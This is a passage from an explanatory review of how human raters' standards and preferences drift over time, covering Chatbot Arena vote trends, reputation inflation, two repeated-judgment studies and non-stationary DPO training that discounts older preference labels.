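Voters chose "both are bad" more often and picked a winner less often, while ties hardly changed. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by less than 2 points in either direction between January and August 2024 (95% interval), whereas "both are bad" gained about 14 points. If voters had become less attentive in general, the stronger model's share would probably have moved towards 50%.

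The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level in the first months, then partly recovered and stayed 4 to 6 points below it from December. The early months had few votes and a small set of early models, so the fall may reflect peculiarities of those models. The evidence that comparative verdicts held steady therefore comes mainly from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

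A flat average could also hide a change in what voters prioritize. If voters came to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model might win more often in some pairs and less often in others, leaving the average unchanged. Checking this would require tracking the trend separately for each pair.

The monthly rise of 1.71 points is also hard to extrapolate to longer periods. Half the votes concern pairs that voters judged over about two months or less, so the estimate combines many short, overlapping records. Multiplying it by the length of the study gives a rise of about 26 points, but Chen and colleagues' month-by-month estimates put the rise from May 2023 to August 2024 at 17.8 points, or about 1.2 a month. The rate was 1.10 points a month for pairs judged over at least six months, mostly early open models, and 1.48 for the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, whose "both are bad"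 share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters became harsher by every estimate, but Chen and colleagues' annualized figure of about 21 points is probably too high for a forecast.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" rose from 19.4% to 20.6% of all votes. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, because voters' standards rose about as fast as the answers improved.

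More "both are bad" votes can also affect a leaderboard, depending on how it counts them. Chen and colleagues counted each as half a win for each model. Suppose a stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 64% of votes have a winner, its score is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2 = 61%. If only 50% do, its score falls to 58%. Its lead on Arena's rating scale then shrinks from about 75 points to 58, although voters who pick a winner still prefer it just as often. The order of the models is much less sensitive. Ratings that left out both ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes had a correlation of 0.999 with the original ratings.

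### Harder questions, altered models or a new page

Voters could have become harsher because they asked harder questions, because the models ran with different settings, or because the site changed. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by controlling for it or by restricting the votes they analyzed.

| Votes and adjustments | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
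| Allowing for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions without follow-up | 1.30 |
| Questions that recur often on the site | 1.61 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Allowing for the eleven largest changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Allowing for all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 |
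| Without the last week | 1.56 |

The rise was statistically significant in every row except the one for recurring questions, which had too few votes for a precise estimate.

The public record of votes includes seven labels for each question, such as whether it requires problem solving or specialist knowledge, but not the question itself. One language model assigned all the labels using the same written criteria, so their meaning shouldn't have drifted. But the labels are coarse, so a request for a short program could have the same labels as a request for a complicated one. People may have moved from short programs to complicated ones as they learned what AI could do.

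Chen and colleagues calculated how strong such unrecorded differences would have to be to account for the whole trend. The recorded features of questions and conversations explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If the unrecorded features were related to time in the same way, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain about 23%. That is a lot for a vote that also depends on taste and chance, although weaker unrecorded differences could account for part of the rise.

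Even a frozen model can write different answers if the company running it changes the hidden instructions or the length limit. Chen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the length of answers. Only eight of the 40 models passed their stability test. Answers from one version of Llama 3 grew by 5.9% a month, although its weights were fixed. "Both are bad" votes rose more slowly among the stable models, so changed settings may have contributed to the overall trend, but the rise was still clear. The check could not detect a change in settings that made answers worse without changing their length.

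The page changes had little direct effect. The share of "both are bad" votes rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the eleven largest changes, the same as at the comparison dates. However, the size of the estimated trend varied considerably with how finely Chen and colleagues divided the period between changes.

On 7 August 2024, about when a new top-rated model arrived, the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs of unchanged models jumped by 8.7 points. Daily traffic also rose, from about 5,800 votes to 7,500. The jump was probably too sudden to come from people gradually adjusting their standards. A change in who was voting seems more likely. The monthly figure for August may be too high, because half of it comes from the week of the jump.

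### Regular voters and newcomers

If sceptics had replaced enthusiasts among the voters between 2023 and 2024, verdicts would have become harsher even if nobody changed their mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 people who voted over a period of at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among those who judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is less precise because it rests on only 11,642 votes.

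Practice on the site explains only a small part of the rise. Adjusting for the number of votes each person had already cast reduced it from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

People who arrived later were also harsher from the start. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. A change in who was voting would explain the difference between early and late arrivals, but not the change among people who stayed. Both patterns would appear if people brought standards from the AI they use elsewhere and kept raising them.

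The main weakness of this evidence is that each "voter" is a network address. Everyone in an office may share one, and one person may have several. If an enthusiast voted from an office and a sceptical colleague voted there later, the data would show one voter becoming harsher. A regular visitor with a new address would count as a newcomer, which could make newcomers seem more experienced than they were. These errors blur the distinction between the two groups, but they don't explain why votes on unchanged models became harsher overall.

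### A standard based on everything a person has seen

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed from experiments on vision. According to the theory, people judge things against a reference level formed from past experience. If they encounter better things, the reference level rises and the same thing seems worse than it did before.

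Arena voters can form this reference level from any AI model, including ones they use at work. An unchanged model can therefore lose approval because its competitors improve. Earlier research on software satisfaction mostly studied people's expectations of the product they were using.

The theory also predicts that one good answer will have little effect. Suppose a voter's reference level is the average quality of the last 200 answers they read, which is 5. One answer of quality 9 raises it by only 0.02. If the voter then reads 200 new answers with an average quality of 7, the reference level rises to 7.

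Arena allows a good test of this prediction because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, and in one version of the test they were very slightly milder. The rise therefore probably doesn't come from a brief contrast with the previous answer, though the test can't show that long experience with better models caused it.

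The effect of using stronger AI is hard to isolate because almost everything about AI changed at once. The average rating of the models on Arena rose so steadily that its correlation with time was 0.99. Advertising, news coverage and people's ambitions for AI may have grown just as steadily. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others use weaker AI before everyone judges the same stored answers.

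Raised expectations don't always lower ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six AI models. An introductory page described the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one. Before using it, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, although the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work.

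The two results are compatible because they concern different expectations. In the experiment, people expected more from a particular model and rated it higher as a result. Arena voters may have come to expect more from AI in general, but they didn't know which model had written an answer, so its name couldn't affect their ratings. Morabito and colleagues point out that hiding the name works only if people can't recognize a model from its answers. Where users see the name, as in most products, a famous new model might get higher ratings at first and lower ones as users come to expect more from AI in general.

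It is also unclear how much of the change on Arena came from a higher threshold and how much from closer reading. The difference matters for training, since closer reading would make the later votes more accurate. If voters had become much better at noticing flaws, they might have picked the stronger model more often, but in 2024 they didn't. This is only weak evidence for a higher threshold, because closer reading could also have uncovered more flaws in both models' answers. Chen and colleagues propose testing voters on answers with planted mistakes. If voters in a later year miss fewer of them, they are reading more closely.

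### Subtracting the shared shift

Seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most votes over at least four months had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company that tracked only its own model would probably have concluded that it was getting worse.

Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly shift on pairs that don't include the model, which removed most of this rise. Suppose "both are bad" votes rise from 12% in January to 20% in June on one model's pairs, while such votes rise by 7 points on pairs without it. The corrected figure for June is 13%, so only one of the eight points needs an explanation specific to this model.

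The test is convincing because the correction for each model used none of that model's votes. The correction worked well partly because the rise was similar for weak and strong pairs, at 1.63 points a month in the weakest third and 1.75 in the strongest. But the rise was faster for models with published weights than for dated commercial ones, so references of only one type could leave part of the shift uncorrected or remove too much.

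The correction doesn't depend on why votes changed. It removes the effects of both harder questions and stricter voters, provided that each affects all models about equally. This is useful for tracking a product, but the correction's success doesn't prove that voters' standards changed. Chen and colleagues note that stored answers to fixed questions would be a stricter reference, because the models on Arena kept receiving new questions.

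### A market where ratings rose instead

Standards can also drift the other way. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average seller ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces. They studied one in detail, a site where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and rate them afterwards. The share of five-star ratings there rose from 33% to 85% in six years, according to the article's 2020 manuscript.

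Freelancers may have improved, so the researchers compared the stars with what employers wrote. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Between 2006 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the text of the later reviews would have earned only 4.25 by the early standard. The share of the rise that the text doesn't explain is

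(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Exactly how much of the rise in ratings came from lower standards is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier draft, put the share at 35–45% or more, and the published abstract gives it only as "much". If written praise also became more generous, the true share would be higher.

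The likely cause is that employers are reluctant to give bad ratings, because the freelancer may complain or because they may not want to harm the freelancer by losing them work. As high ratings become normal, four stars start to look like a warning and do more damage, so employers become more reluctant to give them.

The site also asked employers for private ratings. Over nine months, the private ratings fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28% gave more than four stars in public. When the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, those started to rise too, though the written reviews changed little. Employers' opinions of the work had apparently changed less than their willingness to make them public, so the rise in ratings is only partly recalibration.

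Arena voters have no such reason to be generous, because the models are anonymous and nobody loses work over one vote. Paid labellers may be in between. They may find it easier to accept an answer if the project requires a written explanation for every rejection, or if they know that a colleague wrote the answer. A developer therefore can't assume that every group of raters becomes harsher as AI improves.

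Chen and colleagues mention a remedy by Garg and Johari, who redefined the levels of a rating scale in words. In their experiment on an online labour market, 80.6% of freelancers received the highest number of stars, but fewer than 36% received the most positive phrase. The phrase ratings also didn't rise during the test. The phrases probably helped because it is harder to call everyone exceptional than to give everyone five stars.

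The wording of the rating statement would matter for AI answers. "Better than most answers I've seen" would prompt people to compare an answer with others they have seen, so the statement's meaning would change as models improved. "Contains no factual errors" should be more stable, although people may still become better at finding errors.

### Pooling labels from different years

Many projects collect labels that resemble "both are bad", such as whether an answer is acceptable or safe. The Arena results suggest that mixing such labels from different years can make a better model look worse.

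Suppose annotators reject 15.5% of an old model's answers in 2023 and 18% of a new model's answers in 2024. A reward model trained on both sets, without dates, would learn that the new model's answers are slightly less acceptable. But if annotators' standards rose as much as they did for the fourteen pairs on Arena, they would have rejected 23.3% of the old model's answers in 2024, which makes the new model 5.3 points better by the 2024 standard. Further training on the pooled labels could push the language model back towards the old model's style.

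Including some of the old model's answers in the 2024 work would reveal the problem. Storing dates alone would not be enough, because the developer still could not tell a change in the annotators from a change in the answers.

Chen and colleagues also recommend asking two separate questions about each comparison: which answer is better, and whether each one is acceptable. Arena's buttons combine these questions, so a voter who rejects both answers can't say which was better, and one who picks a winner can't say whether the loser was good enough. With separate questions, stricter voters would still compare the answers they reject, so harder prompts wouldn't gradually drop out of the comparative data.

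Whether to remove the drift depends on the purpose of the labels. A developer who wants to know whether a model has improved since 2023 needs to hold the 2023 standard fixed. The current standard is more useful for deciding whether an answer is good enough to show to users today, even if some answers that users once liked would now fail it. Chen and colleagues suggest that evaluation sites publish scores under both standards.

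Estimating the size of any correction would require new data, because Arena's voters chose to spend their time comparing AI models and the records end in August 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, and standards may have risen faster or more slowly than before, or begun to differ between uses such as programming and conversation.

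## Two studies that put the same questions to the same people again

A "voter" in the Chatbot Arena data is a network address, which several people may share. Two research teams avoided this problem by recruiting participants and following each one over several sessions, repeating some items unchanged among new ones. Scientists scored research ideas in one study, and members of the public chose between hypothetical kidney patients in the other.

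### Scientists who scored the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* surveyed 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University twice, a median of 23 days apart. Each survey contained seven research ideas in random order, six from an AI system and one from a human-written paper. The human idea was the same both times, and participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

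For each research area, the team based this anchor item on a published paper close to the participant's field but written by other people. A language model summarized the paper in the same format as the AI ideas. A peculiarity of one paper therefore affected only a few participants, but each person had only one human-written anchor.

Participants rated every idea on eight criteria, including originality, clarity, effectiveness and how easy it would be to carry out. They also gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10.

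### Fitting the AI system to the first ratings

Before the first survey, a language model wrote 100 ideas for each participant by combining a recent paper from the participant's area with a highly cited paper from the same department or another one. An AI judge then scored the ideas on the eight criteria, following the same instructions as the scientists. The team had to guess how to weight the criteria, and gave a quarter of the weight to originality, a quarter to how far an idea departed from established thinking, and the rest to the other six. The highest-scoring ideas went into the first survey.

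The team then adjusted the judge to match the ratings that 41 faculty members had given in the first survey. (Only 21 of them went on to complete the second.) For each criterion, they fitted a straight line that converts the judge's scores into the scores a scientist would give:

adjusted score = a + b × AI judge's score

This corrects a judge that is, for example, too generous about originality. They then estimated how much each adjusted score should count:

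predicted overall score = c + w₁ × adjusted originality + w₂ × adjusted clarity + …

They used ridge regression for this step, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. The adjusted judge re-scored the same 100 ideas, and the six it scored highest went into the second survey. If the scientists' standard had stayed the same and the judge had learned it well, these ideas should have scored higher than the first six.

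The judge probably hadn't learned it very well. In an earlier version of the paper, the correlation between the judge's scores and the scientists' rose from 0.19 to 0.32 after the adjustment. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the scientists' scores, so the judge could easily have failed to find better ideas even if nobody's standard had changed.

### Did the scientists become more lenient?

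The AI ideas gained 0.29 points and the anchor gained 0.44. Subtracting the anchor's gain leaves −0.16 (calculated from unrounded gains), with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The data are compatible with a substantial decline or with a real improvement larger than the original 0.29.

The anchor's gain is also uncertain. If there had been no real shift, chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in eight (P = 0.12). The spread of individual changes implies an interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.0 for the average shift. One person's score would have to change by 4.4 points for the researchers to confidently distinguish the change from ordinary inconsistency.

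The result also depends on a few people. The researchers repeated the analysis with several common rules for leaving out extreme values.

| Participants left out | Participants remaining | Anchor's gain | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One | 62 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Three | 60 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Four | 59 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Leaving out one person lowers the average gain from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person must have raised their score by about nine points out of ten. They may have changed their mind completely, or misread the idea or the scale on one of the two occasions. The earlier version of the paper reported apparently much stronger evidence, a gain of 0.61 with a P value of 0.005, after excluding three people for extreme inconsistency. Excluding people because their anchor scores changed a lot is risky when the study is trying to measure the size of that change.

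More anchors would have helped, because with this much inconsistency it would take about 200 repeated ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.44. The study may already contain that many. Both sets of AI ideas came from the same pool, and on average 2.78 of the six in the second survey had also appeared in the first. With the human idea, that makes almost four repeated ideas per person, or about 240 in total. These would need careful analysis because the judge had learned from the first ratings. It may have favoured ideas that had scored well partly by luck, and their scores would then tend to fall the second time.

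The repeated ideas also affect the estimate of improvement. When only the AI ideas that were new in the second survey are counted, the gain is 0.57 points, or 0.12 after the correction, whereas the corrected gain for all the AI ideas is slightly negative. Neither corrected figure is good evidence of a change in quality.

Another possibility is that the human idea gained because people were reading it for the second time and found it easier to follow. New ideas wouldn't have this advantage, so the correction would subtract too much. To check this, the researchers asked a separate group of 24 people to rate the same seven ideas in both surveys. Their scores rose by an average of 0.13 (interval −0.24 to 0.51). The researchers take this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey doesn't raise scores by itself. But if scientists' standards had generally become more lenient, this group's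 scores should have risen too. The interval includes both zero and 0.44, so it doesn't rule out either explanation.

### Priorities that stayed the same on average

To test for reprioritization, the researchers estimated how strongly each of the eight criteria predicted the overall score and checked whether this changed between the surveys. None of these weights changed significantly. In the earlier version of the analysis, effectiveness, clarity and originality had the largest weights. An idea's departure from established thinking had almost no weight, although the team's initial formula had given it a quarter of the total.

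A non-significant change doesn't show that the weights were stable. In that earlier analysis, the largest weights were between 0.5 and 0.6, each with a standard error of about 0.08. The difference between two such weights has a standard error of at least 0.11, so a fall from 0.55 to 0.35 could easily have gone undetected. To show stability, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then show that the interval for the change in each weight excludes a change of that size.

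The analysis also estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so opposite changes in different scientists could have cancelled out. The study couldn't test this because each person rated only seven ideas per survey, too few to estimate eight weights for each person.

### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected enough answers to estimate each person's priorities separately. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Some researchers have proposed using AI to make such decisions in line with the public's values, which the system would have to learn from people's choices.

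Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. In each session, participants made 60 choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, and most of the others were random combinations of features. In one repeated case, patient A had waited seven years and had no children, while patient B had waited three years, had two children and was less likely to reject the kidney. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions at random to make repeated cases harder to recognize.

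The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and all five spanned a little over eight days. Two thirds of those who had passed the attention checks dropped out before completing a third session. The people who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so the public may be less consistent than the results suggest.

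### Two measures of stability

Response stability measures how consistently a person answers a repeated case:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

Someone who saw a case ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, participants gave their less common answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

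This measure ignores the order of the answers. A person who chose A in the first five showings and B in the last five has probably changed their mind, but has the same response stability (0.5) as a person who alternated between A and B and shows no trend.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was greater in cases a person found difficult, and among people who used more features or took longer to answer. But random inconsistency also affects close calls most, even in a person whose priorities are fixed. The researchers also estimated difficulty from each person's own choices. Erratic choices make every feature seem less important, so the two patients' scores are closer together and each case seems more difficult.

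Model stability measures whether a person's priorities seem to stay the same. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 choices to estimate how much each feature counted. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random cases and compared the predictions. Like kappa, the measure corrects for chance. If the two models agree on 85% of the cases and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.70.

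Low model stability doesn't necessarily mean that priorities have changed either. Sixty choices give only rough estimates of eight weights, so two models of the same unchanging person will differ. This error should be about the same whether the sessions are two or eight days apart, whereas drift should make sessions agree less the further apart they are. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. This is their most direct evidence of drift across the whole group, and it suggests that time explains very little of the difference between sessions.

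### Changes within a session and between sessions

Because each repeated case appeared twice per session, the data allow a better test. Suppose a person chooses patient A with a 90% probability throughout the study. Any two of their answers will differ 18% of the time, whether they gave them minutes or days apart. If the probability instead falls from 90% in the first session to 60% in the last, two answers within the first session differ 18% of the time and two within the last differ 48% of the time, an average of 33%. An answer from the first session and one from the last differ 42% of the time. The additional nine percentage points come from the change in the person's preference. In general,

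extra disagreement between sessions = (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing patient A in the two sessions.

Keswani and colleagues report a rate of 6–20% that combines changes within and between sessions. Some of this instability could therefore be drift, or all of it could be inconsistency that would appear even within a single session.

The data they collected should allow this comparison. With 404 people, six cases and at least three sessions, the data include about 7,000 pairs of answers from the same session, probably enough to detect an average excess of two or three percentage points. Small individual changes would be hard to find, since a preference that moves by 10 percentage points adds only one point of disagreement. People might also remember a case from earlier in the same session and repeat their answer, which would make the disagreement between sessions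 look larger by comparison.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Estimated priorities | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
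| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each counted |

The first two rows show systematic reprioritization. These people tended to simplify their decisions as the study went on, and there is no obvious reason why random inconsistency would produce that trend. The rows also show that people can keep giving the same answers to six cases while their reasons become narrower.

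The evidence about the last group is weaker. Keswani and colleagues measured how much the weights had changed by squaring the changes from each session to the next and adding them up. This total can only increase, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) partly results from how it is defined.

The measure can also give a higher score to noise than to drift. Suppose the estimated weight on waiting time alternates between 0.30 and 0.40 over five sessions, starting and ending at 0.30. The total is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. If the weight instead rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.40, the total is only 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025. Comparing the first session with the last would show whether the weights had moved in a consistent direction.

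### Predicting people whose answers change

The researchers then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. One model used a small neural network to give each patient a priority score, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two patients' scores into the probability that the person would choose one over the other. The researchers trained it on 80% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. It made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

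Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives an unusual answer 20% of the time at random, even a perfect model of their priorities will be wrong about 20% of the time. The language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's pooled answers, had a smaller gap of 0.05, but it made more errors for every group, including the most stable.

If a person's priorities are changing, a model's predictions of their choices should get worse with time. To test this, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tracked its errors over the later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not on the second. The table uses their regression results to estimate how many percentage points the error rate rises when the number of choices since training grows tenfold, for example from 6 to 60.

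| Group | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable priorities | +1.4 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Stable answers, unstable priorities | −0.2 | +1.4 | +5.8 | −1.2 |
| Unstable answers, stable priorities | +3.2 | +3.2 | −0.7 | +5.1 |
| Unstable answers, unstable priorities | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +5.3 |

Predictions tended to get worse over time, but the size of the change varied irregularly between groups. In three of the four columns, error rose about as much for people with stable priorities and unstable answers as it did for the least stable group. Right after training, the model's error rate was already 6 to 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and the later increase in both groups was smaller than that initial gap. Most of the difficulty in predicting the least stable group therefore comes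 from inconsistency that was present from the start, and the ageing of the model adds a few points.

Tiredness could cause some of the increase. Sessions averaged about 22 minutes, so people might have answered less carefully towards the end. If so, errors should rise during each session and drop back at the start of the next one. A lasting change in priorities would leave the errors high after a rest.

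### A moved level or changed priorities

The two studies seem to point to different kinds of response shift. The scientists' overall scores may have risen while their priorities stayed the same, which would be recalibration. Some of the people choosing between kidney patients came to rely on fewer features, which is reprioritization.

However, each study could detect only some kinds of change. The kidney study couldn't have found a shift in the overall level of scores, like the one the scientists' scores suggest, because such a shift cancels out in a comparison. The study of research ideas had too few ratings per person to find individual changes in priorities like those among the kidney participants.

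A single study could test for both kinds of change if, in each session, scientists scored 30 stored ideas and chose the better idea in each of 30 stored pairs.

The people and tasks were also very different. Scientists judge research ideas as part of their work and may have firm views about what makes one good. Most members of the public have probably never had to choose between kidney patients, so some may have been working out their priorities during the study.

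### Which changes should an AI system follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should learn a person's earlier moral preferences, the later ones, an average or something else when those preferences change over time. They say the answer depends on why the preferences changed. They consider a change legitimate if the person's judgment has developed with experience and reflection, and arbitrary if the change comes from fatigue, inattention or a similar influence.

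The participants who simplified their decisions could fit either description. Eight features are a lot to consider 60 times in a row, and a tired person may look only at years of life gained. A developer would then want to learn from the early choices, made when the person was still considering all eight. But people often start with complicated reasons and discover what matters to them by making decisions. If this happened here, the later choices reflect a more settled view.

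People who kept changing their answers are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a preference yet. If so, the developer should show them more cases and wait. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study in which Converse asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion. Alternatively, the kidney participants may have thought hard about each case because so much was at stake. An AI system could then reasonably learn from their current answers while pointing out where they conflict.

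What the system should learn depends on which of these interpretations is right. Suppose a person favours the patient who has waited longer in 80% of early choices and 50% of later ones. The system should learn the 50% rate if the person changed their mind after careful thought, but the 80% rate if they were tired. Pooling equal numbers of early and late choices gives 65%, which is wrong in both cases.

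*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a probability, which can vary between comparisons, that the recorded choice is the reverse of what the person preferred. If people prefer answer A 88% of the time but 10% of the labels are reversed by mistake, A wins only about 80% of the recorded choices, and a method like this is meant to recover the 88%. This is appropriate for lapses of attention, but if some people have changed their minds about A, the method could treat their new view as an error. Giving recent choices more weight has the opposite problem, because a tired person's last answers would count the most.

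### Why choices alone can't tell

Two participants could both consider waiting time and dependent children in the first session but only waiting time in the fifth. One might have decided that parents shouldn't have priority over people without children, while the other might have stopped reading the whole description. If they make the same choices, any method that uses only those choices has to treat them the same. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, and call for data about people's reasons.

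Attention checks catch only the clearest cases of inattention. In the kidney study, one patient in each check would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney, so someone who read only one or two features could still pass. Ghafouri and colleagues make a stronger argument that inattention doesn't fully explain inconsistency in other rating data. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on an item's content and wording. But a person can be attentive during an easy item and careless during a long or difficult one.

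Experiments can identify some arbitrary influences without asking people for their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0. Across three such pairs of prompts, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Since the wording shouldn't affect how harmful a request is, a preference that depends on the wording is a poor target for training. The kidney researchers had randomly swapped the patients' positions on the screen, so they could similarly check whether people's changed answers followed those positions.

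A change that survives these tests may still have an arbitrary cause. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. Requiring stability over time is a problem here, because someone who has just revised their view for good reasons would fail. Further sessions could show whether the new view lasts, but a new habit of reading only one line might last too.

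Asking people about their reasons is more direct, though their accounts aren't always accurate. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. These reports differed most from participants' choices in the two groups with the most stable answers, probably because those participants said they had considered more features than they actually used. Some may have described how they thought they ought to decide.

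It may work better to show people two of their own conflicting answers, with the full description of the case, and ask which one they now stand by and why. Someone who had stopped reading the descriptions might notice the children and return to the earlier answer, while someone who had changed their mind could explain the new one. This wouldn't resolve every conflict. A tired participant might start looking only at waiting time to save effort, and later decide that it is the fairest rule. The developer would then have to decide whether the preference's arbitrary origin matters more than the person's considered approval of it.

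## Training that gives old preferences less weight

A developer who wants a model to follow people's current preferences has to decide what to do with labels from earlier months. Son and colleagues' method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), keeps the old labels but gives them less weight as they age. It modifies direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on comparisons.

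### Ordinary direct preference optimization

Standard RLHF trains a reward model on people's choices, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. It makes the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it is under a frozen copy of the model saved before this training.

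DPO uses the change in an answer's probability as its score:

score = τ × ln(probability now / probability in the frozen copy)

A larger τ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The full formula also contains a constant, but it is the same for both answers and cancels. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, and the loss for each comparison is

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

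where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Before training, both scores are 0, so the model gives the chosen answer a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The scores are now 0.23 and −0.23, the chance rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49.

This loss doesn't include the date of a choice, so if raters preferred full answers in January and short ones in June, both sets of labels count equally.

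### A weight that depends on a label's age

Son and colleagues start from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores can change over time:

P(i preferred to j at time t) = σ(rᵢ(t) − rⱼ(t))

Statisticians had already used models of this kind for sports tournaments. NS-DPO doesn't estimate the scores for every period. It estimates only the current ones, at step T, and multiplies the loss for each label from an earlier step t by

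weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Labels from the newest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a label 20 steps older has a weight of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and one 50 steps older has a weight of about 0.08. The weights across all steps sum to at most 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the effective window is about 20 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

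How fast a given γ discounts old labels depends on whether a step is a day, a week or a batch. At γ = 0.95, labels lose half their weight in about two weeks if a step is a day, and in about three months if a step is a week.

The choice of γ balances following a change against averaging out random inconsistency. Suppose a project has 100 steps with the same number of labels in each, and answer A's share of choices falls from 65% to 29%, as in the earlier reprioritization example. The table shows what a model would learn from all the labels together.

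| | Ordinary DPO | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share if the change came 50 steps ago | 47% | 32% | 29% |
| A's share if the change came 10 steps ago | 61% | 50% | 30% |
| Equally weighted steps that would give the same precision | 100 | 39 | 6 |

With γ = 0.95, the model nearly reaches the current 29% if preferences changed long ago, but learns a tie if they changed recently. A γ of 0.7 works in both cases, but the resulting estimate is only as precise as an estimate from six steps of labels.

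### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues prove a limit on the model's expected regret, which is how much less reward its answers earn, by the current standard, than those of the best possible model. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

Here n is the number of labels, d is the number of features that determine an answer's score, and B is the total distance that the ideal weights on those features move during the project. If B stays the same, halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels. Comparable methods that assume constant preferences need only four times as many.

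In practice, B may grow as more labels are collected. The proof assumes a fixed minimum and maximum number of labels per step, so collecting many more labels takes more steps. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n and the limit rises. More data improves the guarantee only if drift slows down enough.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on B, since the recommended discount is

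γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

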